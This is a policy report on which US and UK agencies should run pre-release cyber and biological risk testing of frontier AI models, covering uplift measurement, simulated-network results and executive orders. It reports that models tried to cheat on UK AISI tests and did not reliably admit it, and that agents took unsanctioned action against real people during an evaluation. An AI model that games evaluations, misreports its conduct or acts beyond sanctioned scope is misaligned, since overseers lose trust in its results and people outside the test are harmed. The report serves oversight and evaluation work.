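# Which government agencies should assess frontier AI models for cyber and biological risk, and how offensive and defensive mandates shape that role

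## The models, the risks and the agencies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The skills that make such a model useful to programmers and biologists could also help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Governments have begun to test frontier models for both risks. When they do so before the developer releases the model to the public, the work is called a pre-release assessment.

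When a developer finishes a model and suspects that it can break into networks, someone in government should test it, but it isn't obvious which agency. An intelligence agency employs people who break into foreign networks and would recognise a dangerous skill. A cyber defence agency works every day with the hospitals, banks and water companies that an attacker might target. A standards body has less experience of attack or defence, but it specialises in measurement and can publish most of what it finds. The developer needs the results, and the makers of any software that the model can break would like them too, preferably before attackers learn of the flaw. The choice of tester partly determines who sees the results, because intelligence agencies keep most of their work secret.

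The question became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic, an American developer, withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic called the model "far ahead" of others in cybersecurity, let a select group of approved organisations use it and briefed senior US officials, according to Gold's CNN story of 5 May, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. Governments, banks and utility companies were alarmed. Also on 5 May, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI would let its testing centre examine their models before launch. The centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations. The new agreements built on earlier partnerships and also covered research and testing after release, according to CDO Magazine's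 *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that the centre had fewer staff and less computing power than the big technology companies. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to voluntarily provide up to 30 days of early access to certain models. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

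### Uplift and thresholds

Testers try to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what they could do with other available tools. A model that can explain how to break into a network is not dangerous for that reason alone, because books and websites explain it too.

Suppose a tester gives each of 200 novices the same task on a practice network. One hundred are allowed to use only a search engine, and 5 of them finish. The other hundred are also allowed to use the model, and 15 finish. The model raises the completion rate from 5% to 15%, which is an uplift of 10 percentage points, or a threefold increase.

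Both figures are useful because either can mislead by itself. A rise from 50 finishers in 100 to 60 would also be 10 points, but only a 1.2-fold increase. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 would again be threefold, but only 0.2 percentage points. How much a government should worry depends on how many people try and what happens when they succeed. With 2,000 attempts, that last rise would mean about 6 successes instead of 2. The extra four would be a nuisance if they were defaced websites but a catastrophe if they were epidemics.

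The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. If its members could use an older model that anyone can download, and 12 of them finished instead of 5, the new model's uplift would drop to 3 points even though the model itself was unchanged. So as free models improve, the measured uplift of each new model may well shrink while the total help available to an attacker grows. The result depends on who takes part, too. Experts who would all finish the task without the model show no uplift by this measure, even if the model cuts their time from a week to an afternoon.

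The trial is also small, at 200 people. The standard error of the difference is √(0.05 × 0.95/100 + 0.15 × 0.85/100), or about 4.2 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval around the 10-point difference runs from roughly 2 to 18 points. An agency with only that result could not tell a developer whether the uplift was slight or serious.

A threshold is a test result, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government starts to treat a model differently. For example, the developer might delay the release or limit it to customers it has vetted. A threshold can be based on uplift or on how well people do with the model, and that choice can decide whether the model crosses it. On the first set of numbers above, the model would cross a threshold of "10 in 100 novices succeed with it" but not one of "20 points of uplift". Whoever writes the threshold therefore has at least as much influence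 as whoever runs the test, and they may work for different agencies. In the United States, the government's threshold for cyber capabilities is classified. Under the June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model crosses it and so counts as a "covered frontier model". That decision does not let the government block a release, because the order authorises no mandatory licence.

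### What each agency is for

Three kinds of agency could do the testing: signals intelligence agencies, cyber defence agencies, and measurement and standards bodies. The United States and Britain have all three, but divide responsibilities among them differently.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence, which NSA's *Mission Is Just The Beginning* defines as intelligence from foreign targets' electronic signals and systems, such as communications, radar and weapons systems. It collects abroad under Executive Order 12333, and for some collection, including any that compels American telecommunications companies to help, it relies on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. NSA also has a defensive job, which is to protect national security systems, broadly the government's military and intelligence networks, and to help protect the companies that supply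 the armed forces. It describes its mission as both signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and says it "enables computer network operations", the official term that covers breaking into other people's systems.

Britain's equivalent is the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). Section 3 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* lets it monitor, use or interfere with electronic emissions and the equipment that produces them, and advise on cryptography and the protection of information. GCHQ can use its powers of interception and interference only for national security, for economic well-being as affected by people outside the British Islands, or against serious crime. Its advice is not limited to these purposes, and an amendment lets GCHQ give it to outside organisations and the general public. NSA and GCHQ each have a dual mandate, meaning a duty both to break into foreign systems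 and to protect their own country's.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the US Department of Homeland Security, has only a defensive mandate. It describes its mission as leading the national effort to reduce risk to cyber and physical infrastructure. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security § 652* (2019), which Congress has since amended, CISA's director carries out the department's duty to secure federal information systems and gives technical help to the owners of critical infrastructure "upon request". Most power stations and hospitals are not federal property, so this duty to help them begins only when they ask. None of the director's listed duties involves spying on foreign targets or breaking into their networks. CISA receives intelligence from agencies that do such work, and the same section allows NSA to lend it staff, so some offensive expertise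 could reach CISA without a change in its mission.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does much the same work as part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The government formed it in 2016 from parts of GCHQ, the domestic security service MI5 and other departments. NCSC's *what we do* describes a national technical authority that publishes guidance and helps organisations recover from attacks. It also has formal roles under British rules on the security of network and information systems. According to the ICO, the data protection regulator, these include monitoring incidents, issuing early warnings and giving technical support to sector regulators. A British company that calls NCSC for help after an attack is therefore dealing with part of a signals intelligence agency, unlike an American company that calls CISA.

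The third American candidate is CAISSI, the testing centre at NIST. NIST is a measurement and standards agency, and the centre's tasks reflect that. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those related to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It has also tested foreign models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run the model. The centre has no offensive mission, but its tasks include representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. A company might fairly ask whether it would be quick to report bad news about an American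 model.

UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the nearest British counterpart. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and publishes many of its results. Like the NIST centre, it does not collect foreign intelligence or run the defence of government networks.

Neither the GCHQ sections of the 1994 Act nor the 2019 version of section 652 mentions AI, so anyone who wants GCHQ or CISA to test models has to argue from duties that legislators wrote for other purposes. Most of the candidate agencies are also poorly suited to assessing biological risk. Of the three American bodies, only the NIST centre includes biosecurity in its published mission, and expertise in intercepting radio signals does not obviously help an agency judge a protocol for growing a virus.

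NSA's AI unit, the Super Intelligence Security Center, works mainly on protecting AI systems, including their training data, from attack, theft and damage. According to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the unit is part of the agency's cybersecurity mission and promotes the secure development and use of AI within national security systems and the defence industry. Measuring how much a model would help an attacker is a different job, though it requires some of the same skills. When NSA announced the unit, U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* also listed "evaluation methodology and risk frameworks" among its tasks.

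### The American name changes

The NIST centre has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), so "AISI" in older documents can mean either the American body or the British one. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The centre's acronym gained an extra S in autumn 2026.

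CAISI became CAISSI, and NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center, because of an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order makes "super intelligence", or SI, the official term for AI in the executive branch's correspondence, websites and reports. A week earlier, Trump had argued in his speech to the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order's text, which Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, names neither centre, but the agencies applied its general rule to their own titles. NIST's long-standing topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new heading by the next day. Both new names also appear in joint guidance from NIST, NSA and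 CISA on how developers should handle AI agents that act outside their instructions, which ExecutiveGov covered soon afterwards.

For now the order gives "super intelligence" the existing statutory definition of "artificial intelligence", so the term covers the same technology, although the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new definition. Earlier orders and contracts can keep their wording, so Executive Order 14409 still refers to AI. Researchers already use "superintelligence" to mean an AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out the likely confusion. CAISSI tests commercial models whether or not they are close to that level. Outside the executive branch the usual term is still AI, and only official names require "super intelligence".

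## How cyber uplift is measured, and what offensive expertise adds

A trial that compares novices with and without a model measures uplift directly. In their published cyber tests, UK AISI and the NIST centre usually take a simpler approach, giving the model a target and a goal, letting it work alone and recording how far it gets. Uplift must then be inferred from the result. If a model working alone finishes a job that would take an expert 20 hours, a novice who can type the instruction has gained most of the expert's ability for that job.

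### Preparing the test

Testers first decide what kind of attacker to consider. UK AISI sorts its shorter tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. The 70 tasks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* include 18 for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as data analysts. Another 25 require roughly one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Testers also choose where the attack begins. UK AISI's simulated networks start after the attacker has got in, so a model that is very poor at breaking in could still get full marks.

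Uplift also depends on what else the attacker could use. In the same study, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. An attacker willing to wait may therefore get much of a closed model's help from a free one within a year. However, UK AISI cautioned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the large jumps of April 2026.

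The testers then need the model with its safeguards reduced. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add separate filters that block suspicious use, and testing with both in place measures the refusals as much as the ability. For NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes ran closed American models with their system-level safeguards disabled. Only the developer can supply a closed model this way, so a government tester depends on the developer's cooperation however good its own hackers are. Open-weight models are easier to test; when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, UK AISI tried again a few times.

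A model in this state is also dangerous to test. AISI has disclosed that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. An agency that does this work needs a secure facility as well as good tests.

Finally, the testers give the model software tools and a computing budget, usually counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI studied the budget's effect with Irregular, a private company that tests models' hacking abilities, and reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that each doubling raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million is about 4.3 doublings. If each one added 5 points, a model that scored 10% on the small budget would score nearly 32% on the large one, crossing a 25% threshold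 without any change to the model itself.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that, on the small budget, the best recent models could complete tasks that take an expert about 2 hours, 80% of the time. On the large budget, the figure was about 14 hours. A 100-million-token attempt at one of UK AISI's simulated networks cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a modest sum for a government or even a criminal gang. Testers who stop at a low budget are therefore measuring what a poorly funded attacker could do, perhaps without meaning to.

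### Tests of rising realism

UK AISI began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window. Questions take little effort and show whether a model knows the subject, but not whether it can apply that knowledge. So testers moved on to short practical tasks, in which the model must find a weakness in a small system and retrieve a hidden string of text. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

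These tasks quickly became too easy for the strongest models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* showed that by May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt, even on the small budget. Once the strongest models all score near 100%, the test can't rank them or show how much more they can do.

Exploit-development tests are more realistic because they use flaws from real software. The model receives a known flaw and must build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take some control of the target. These tests still measure one skill at a time, but an attack on a company requires many skills in sequence over hours or days.

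UK AISI built simulated networks to test the whole sequence. The one it cites most, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on an imitation corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model normally gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. The last column of the table gives the exact binomial 95% confidence interval for the model's true completion rate, given ten attempts.

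| Model | Reported | Finished all 32 steps | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0–45% | NIST |

The intervals are very wide, so the rise from 3 finishes to 6 between two checkpoints (versions of a model saved during its development) is weak evidence of improvement. If both checkpoints had the same true completion rate, a gap at least that large would turn up about 37% of the time by Fisher's exact test. UK AISI's other network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, provides better evidence. The earlier checkpoint never finished it, and the newer one finished in 3 of 10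 attempts. Average progress also helps because it includes failed attempts. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

The newer checkpoint also had the same product name as the earlier one, so an agency that had tested only the earlier version would have underestimated the model. By August 2026, four publicly released closed models had finished "The Last Ones", and the most capable did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Models are beginning to saturate the range, as they did the short tasks.

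It's also an easy target in some respects. The network has no staff watching it and no defensive software, and a model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a route to the end. UK AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but the institute could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an independent paper that proposes a larger set of simulated networks, criticises existing ones for their small size and fixed attack paths.

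The most realistic tests use live software and human experts. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, ran such trials on GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in September 2026. Its experts gave the model a widely used web browser and an operating system and asked it to find unknown flaws and break in. They supervised for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into that version. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours. Such trials are slow, and two targets are a tiny sample.

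At every level, someone has to read what the model did. Every model that UK AISI checked for cheating tried to cheat on some of the agency's cyber tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes methods that included searching the internet for answers and attacking the test software instead of the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, so UK AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before they publish a capability score.

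### The Kimi K3 assessment

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. The joint assessment by UK AISI and the NIST centre, published on 23 July, came after the model's release but before the planned date for the weights. Once the weights were public, nobody would be able to withdraw the model or add safeguards to every copy.

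The institutes used two tests, "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench. ExploitBench is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that contains 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns partial credit for each stage it completes, from triggering a flaw to being able to run any program on the target.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, which scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. The institutes judged Kimi K3 "significantly below" the leading models on both tests.

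They also placed models on a single scale of cyber ability, using a method based on item response theory, which estimates ability from the difficulty of the tasks a model solves. Each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher would solve it 10 times in 11. Kimi K3's position was less certain than other models' because it rested on ExploitBench alone. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the testers could run, and they labelled the whole assessment preliminary.

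The American models were deliberately run without the system-level safeguards that their public versions have, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore compare ability fairly well, but they probably overstate the American models' lead in the capabilities available to ordinary customers. The assessment suggests that China has not caught up, but Kimi K3 took over a small, weakly defended network by itself in its single complete run, which should still concern organisations such as hospitals.

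### From a score to a judgement about real attacks

A simulated network measures one link in a chain. Suppose attackers make N attempts. Call the chance of getting into a network a, the chance of completing the attack from there when nobody interferes c, and the chance that the defenders fail to stop it u. Then, roughly:

expected successful attacks = N × a × c × u

As an invented example, 1,000 attempts with a = 0.1, c = 0.6 and u = 0.05 give a result of 3. If the model finished half as often, c would fall to 0.3 and the result to 1.5. If defenders instead missed half of the attacks rather than one in twenty, the original 3 would become 30. In reality the factors are linked, since a more skilful model would probably also be better at getting in and staying hidden. Still, "The Last Ones" measures only c, and only for a small network. An evaluator's largest uncertainty may well be about u.

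UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* provides some evidence on that. AISI's engineers gave several models access to a copy of their research platform, with the same detection systems that protect the real one. One model combined five separate steps to reach other users' data, using less than £150 in tokens. A basic commercial detection system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one flagged some, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. This was one organisation's network, and the models began with an ordinary researcher's access, but the result suggests that u is not always small.

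Others are trying to measure the same thing more systematically. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds AI defenders to simulated networks and compares how attacking models do with and without them. Britain's technology department (DSIT) and the NCSC have begun trials in real government cyber defence because, according to their *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), synthetic environments give a limited understanding.

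### Whether the tester needs its own hackers

One argument for having NSA or GCHQ assess frontier models for cyber risk is that only people who break into networks for a living can judge a model that does the same. But "offensive expertise" covers several things, and an agency can have one of them without the others.

Operators know how to carry out an attack, so they can recognise a good one. They can design realistic targets and tell from a transcript whether a model succeeded through skill or luck. When Mythos Preview first failed on "Cooling Tower", UK AISI noticed that it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability against industrial equipment. A tester who looked only at the score would have missed that. NSA and GCHQ have many people with this expertise, but OpenAI also employs some, Irregular sells it as a service, and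 CISA can borrow it from NSA. Outsiders probably lack long practice at staying hidden in networks whose owners are hunting for them, because commercial testers normally work with the owner's permission.

Knowledge of classified networks and their defences is harder to obtain. NSA has it for American military and intelligence systems, and GCHQ has it for their British equivalents. CISA knows the civilian federal networks, which matter just as much to most citizens. An agency could hardly hand over a full plan of a classified network, but it could build an imitation, or run the model against one itself and share the result. Some of this knowledge is for sale. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used unpublished scenarios from a company that supplies simulated networks to armed forces and governments, and some of those scenarios model operations by foreign states. UK AISI could also go through the Government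 Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC runs with UK AISI's parent department. The centre has already worked with UK AISI on a similar exercise.

Intelligence agencies have the strongest claim to know what adversaries lack. A model that writes exploits would save some money for a hostile state that already employs hundreds of people who can write them, but it could expand what a state with a long-standing shortage of such people is able to attack. Civilian testers have to guess which skills an adversary is short of, usually by assuming a generic attacker with a set number of years of experience. NSA and GCHQ may know from intercepted communications. Contractors can't supply equivalent intelligence, but an agency can share a conclusion, such as "group X has the access but not the exploits", without revealing how it knows.

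The fourth input is measurement science, which covers how many attempts to run, how to report the error, how to draw out a model's full ability (called elicitation) and how to spot a meaningless score. NIST and UK AISI do this work. Their joint report on OpenAI's o1 model, which the NIST centre published under its old name, US AISI (2024), has sections on repeated attempts and their cost, on presenting uncertainty and on reviewing transcripts. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July 2026 that NIST would grade models in some areas on exclusive data, which should make it harder for a model to do well by remembering published answers. Measurement science is also the easiest input to share. UK AISI gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, and NSA could download it. Outsiders can't check whether NSA applies such methods to its classified benchmark.

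Civilian bodies can run every kind of test described above, and have run most of them, so the claim that only an agency with its own hackers can judge a frontier model is too strong. The claim is more convincing for the last step, working out what threat a score implies, because secret knowledge of defences and adversaries could change the answer.

### A model that tops every public test

Cyber uplift is hard to assess when a model has perfect public scores but might still fail against a well-defended network. GPT-6 Astra comes close to this case. It scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, but OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because the benchmark's vulnerabilities were old enough to appear in the training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, then recalled a different published one and used that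 instead. OpenAI built a replacement benchmark from 20 newer vulnerabilities. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Irregular tested the same model on 226 challenges that used current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category and never succeeded against a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its protections in place. OpenAI's experts, however, had watched it break into a hardened browser and operating system. The two findings may be compatible, since the targets differed and OpenAI let Astra run for many hours with up to 64 helper agents. But "hardened" can mean different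 things, and its meaning matters because OpenAI's highest risk level, Critical, requires success against hardened systems. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached that level.

None of this directly tests how a model performs against a network that people are monitoring. The closest indirect evidence is Irregular's set of evasion tasks, where Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, which suggests that Astra was no better at avoiding detection even though it had become much better at breaking in.

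A careful civilian evaluator would conclude that such a model could defeat weakly defended networks and produce new exploits for some well-protected software, but that its chances against alert defenders were unknown. The evaluator would probably recommend caution. If the model had memorised old flaws and real defenders would catch it within minutes, that caution would delay a useful product for little benefit. But if the evaluator had set too small a budget, or had treated the lack of any recorded success against defended networks as evidence of safety, it would underestimate the risk.

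NSA could run the model against a realistic copy of a network it protects, with its own defenders on duty. Its operators could read the transcripts and mark where they would have noticed the intruder. Its analysts could identify which foreign groups are good at hiding but poor at writing exploits, since those groups would gain most from a model with Astra's profile.

NSA could also be wrong. Suppose it ran ten attempts against the copy and the model failed every time. A model with a true success rate of 25% would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%, NSA would need about 300 attempts, all of them failures. At $85 an attempt, the tokens would cost about $25,000, which NSA could easily afford. But 300 exercises with skilled human defenders would be much harder to run, so the agency would be tempted to rely on a handful of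 trials and its experts' opinion.

The experts' opinion has its own weaknesses. People who attack networks by hand may dismiss a model for clumsy moves that would get a human operator caught, although an attacker who can easily launch thousands of attempts might not mind being caught in most of them. The choice of network matters even more. A model's failure against a well-staffed military system is weak evidence that it would fail against a town's water company, and NSA knows less about water companies than CISA does. Intelligence about adversaries also goes out of date, and it's likely to be thinnest on the small criminal groups that could do little before they had the model.

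## How the United States, Britain and the European Union divide the work

### The American division of 2024

In October 2024 President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI (archived by the American Presidency Project) that assigned model testing to American agencies. The NIST centre, then called AISI, was to lead voluntary unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical risk, and for a model's ability to act without supervision. NSA was to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of how far a model could accelerate offensive cyber operations. The Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, was to test for nuclear and radiological risk. The memorandum assigned CISA no tests, and CISA was to continue applying the NIST centre's guidance.

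No agency had overall charge of classified biological testing. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the NIST centre had 210 days to draw up a roadmap for it that also covered chemical weapons. The Energy Department then had 60 days to start a pilot project with the necessary facilities. The instructions for nuclear testing were much more precise. The Energy Department had to complete its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. It had to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after changes that might make it more capable, such as fine-tuning (extra training on selected examples).

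Under this plan, the NIST centre would have known more than anyone else about the government's test results. Any agency that tested a model had 30 days to send the centre its findings, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If an agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the centre would pass the warning and any advice to the developer. A company would therefore have heard about NSA's concerns from a civilian body it already dealt with. The centre also had to report to the president at least once a year on its findings and on whether the test methods were good enough. Its remit did not cover the government's own use of AI, so an agency that wanted a model for national security work had to evaluate it for that purpose itself.

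It is unclear how much of this the agencies built. The shortest testing deadline, 120 days, fell in February 2025, a month after Biden left office. President Trump had by then revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but the memorandum survived until 5 June 2026, when section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced it, so the 2024 division of labour is no longer in force. The law firm Crowell & Moring confirms the repeal in its summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

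NSPM-11 does not replace it. The memo is addressed to 15 senior officials, but not the secretary of commerce, and never mentions NIST. Most of it is about getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly, but it gives NSA two jobs related to testing, both due by early October 2026. NSA's AI centre, with the Energy Department and others, must form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology. These partnerships may include vetting staff and joint red-team exercises, in which friendly testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, must also propose standard methods for testing AI in national security settings.

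These jobs mainly involve checking whether a model is secure and reliable enough for the government to depend on, not how much it would help an attacker. The published text assigns nobody to test for biological or nuclear uplift, though the memorandum provides for a classified annex, which may contain more. The Energy Department still has its nuclear expertise and legal authority, but the explicit instruction to use them on frontier models is gone.

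### The NIST centre's agreements

The NIST centre kept testing because the Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 set the goal of keeping the government at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan assigned this work to the centre, in partnership with the developers. The centre also had to examine Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, which has little to do with uplift but takes up the same small staff's time. The plan gave the centre no authority over companies. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* notes that the centre cannot issue regulations, though its findings could prompt a regulator to act.

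The centre gets access to models through agreements with individual companies. It signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre says in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that its directives come from the secretary of commerce and the Action Plan. A later secretary could therefore redirect the centre without asking Congress.

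The May agreements allow, but do not require, developers to supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The centre set up the taskforce in November 2024 with members from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

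The taskforce partly makes up for the loss of the 2024 memorandum. If a developer gives the NIST centre a model that seems unusually good at planning laboratory work, the centre can bring in a biologist from a national laboratory to help judge the answers, and the laboratory doesn't have to negotiate its own access. An NSA operator could do the same for a cyber test. However, the taskforce relies on agencies being willing to lend people, and neither the Action Plan nor the agreements restore the rule that every agency must send its results to the centre within 30 days.

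The centre is in poor shape. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year. One director left within days of his appointment in April. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since done the job on top of his own. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will let politics influence the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

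### What Executive Order 14409 assigns to whom

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed the executive order that created the category of covered frontier model. Section 3 makes the secretaries of the Treasury, War (the administration's second name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security responsible for testing. The head of NSA does the work for the secretary of War, and the head of CISA does it for the secretary of Homeland Security. The deadline was 1 August 2026, 60 days after the signing.

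The section requires these three to consult the White House chief of staff (acting through the National Cyber Director, the president's main adviser on cyber policy), the president's science adviser, and the secretary of commerce (acting through the director of NIST). NIST can therefore advise on the government's main cyber test but has no vote on it, despite its centre's experience.

Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests and scoring, to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and for a threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of NSA makes that determination and must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Defense Department. CISA helps to build the benchmark but only advises on the determination. NIST and the Treasury are not among those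 listed for consultation.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides which models meet it. "Such a determination" follows a phrase about setting the threshold, so it could refer only to that. But clause (b) has developers ask the government whether a particular model "meet[s] the designation", so somebody must also apply the threshold to individual models. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) interprets the order as giving the director both powers, and most discussion of the order assumes the same. On this reading, NSA both sets the threshold and judges models against it, which is one of the main objections to the arrangement.

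The order is less clear about who runs the tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists NSA as the lead agency for the benchmark but describes the agencies' roles in developing it as unclear. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet, describes a process "against which industry may assess their models". That could mean developers bring models to the government, or some of them run the tests themselves in a secure facility. Developers also have no right to their results, because the agencies share assessments only "as appropriate".

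Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that only part of the scheme is voluntary. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label", he wrote, in a post that Breaking Defense quoted. He is right about the text, since the NSA director can designate a model without the developer's consent. But a developer that refuses to cooperate has some protection before release, because NSA can't easily test a closed model it doesn't have. NSA could test the public version, but the safeguards would interfere with the testing and the label would come only after release.

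Clause (b) sets out the voluntary part, under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". They can also choose those partners together to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order requires protection for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, including from theft by insiders.

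The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and software companies on 1 October and to everyone on 15 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September, 30 days before the partners receive the model and 75 days before the public does. Whether officials could keep testing between the two releases would depend on their agreement with the developer. The time needed to decide whether a model is covered seems to fall outside the 30 days, because the government gets access to models that already have that label.

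If a developer releases a model to the public without first giving it to partners, there is no partner release date to count from, although officials would presumably use the launch date instead. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which the order does not mention, because officials can only use a finding that arrives after release to warn defenders.

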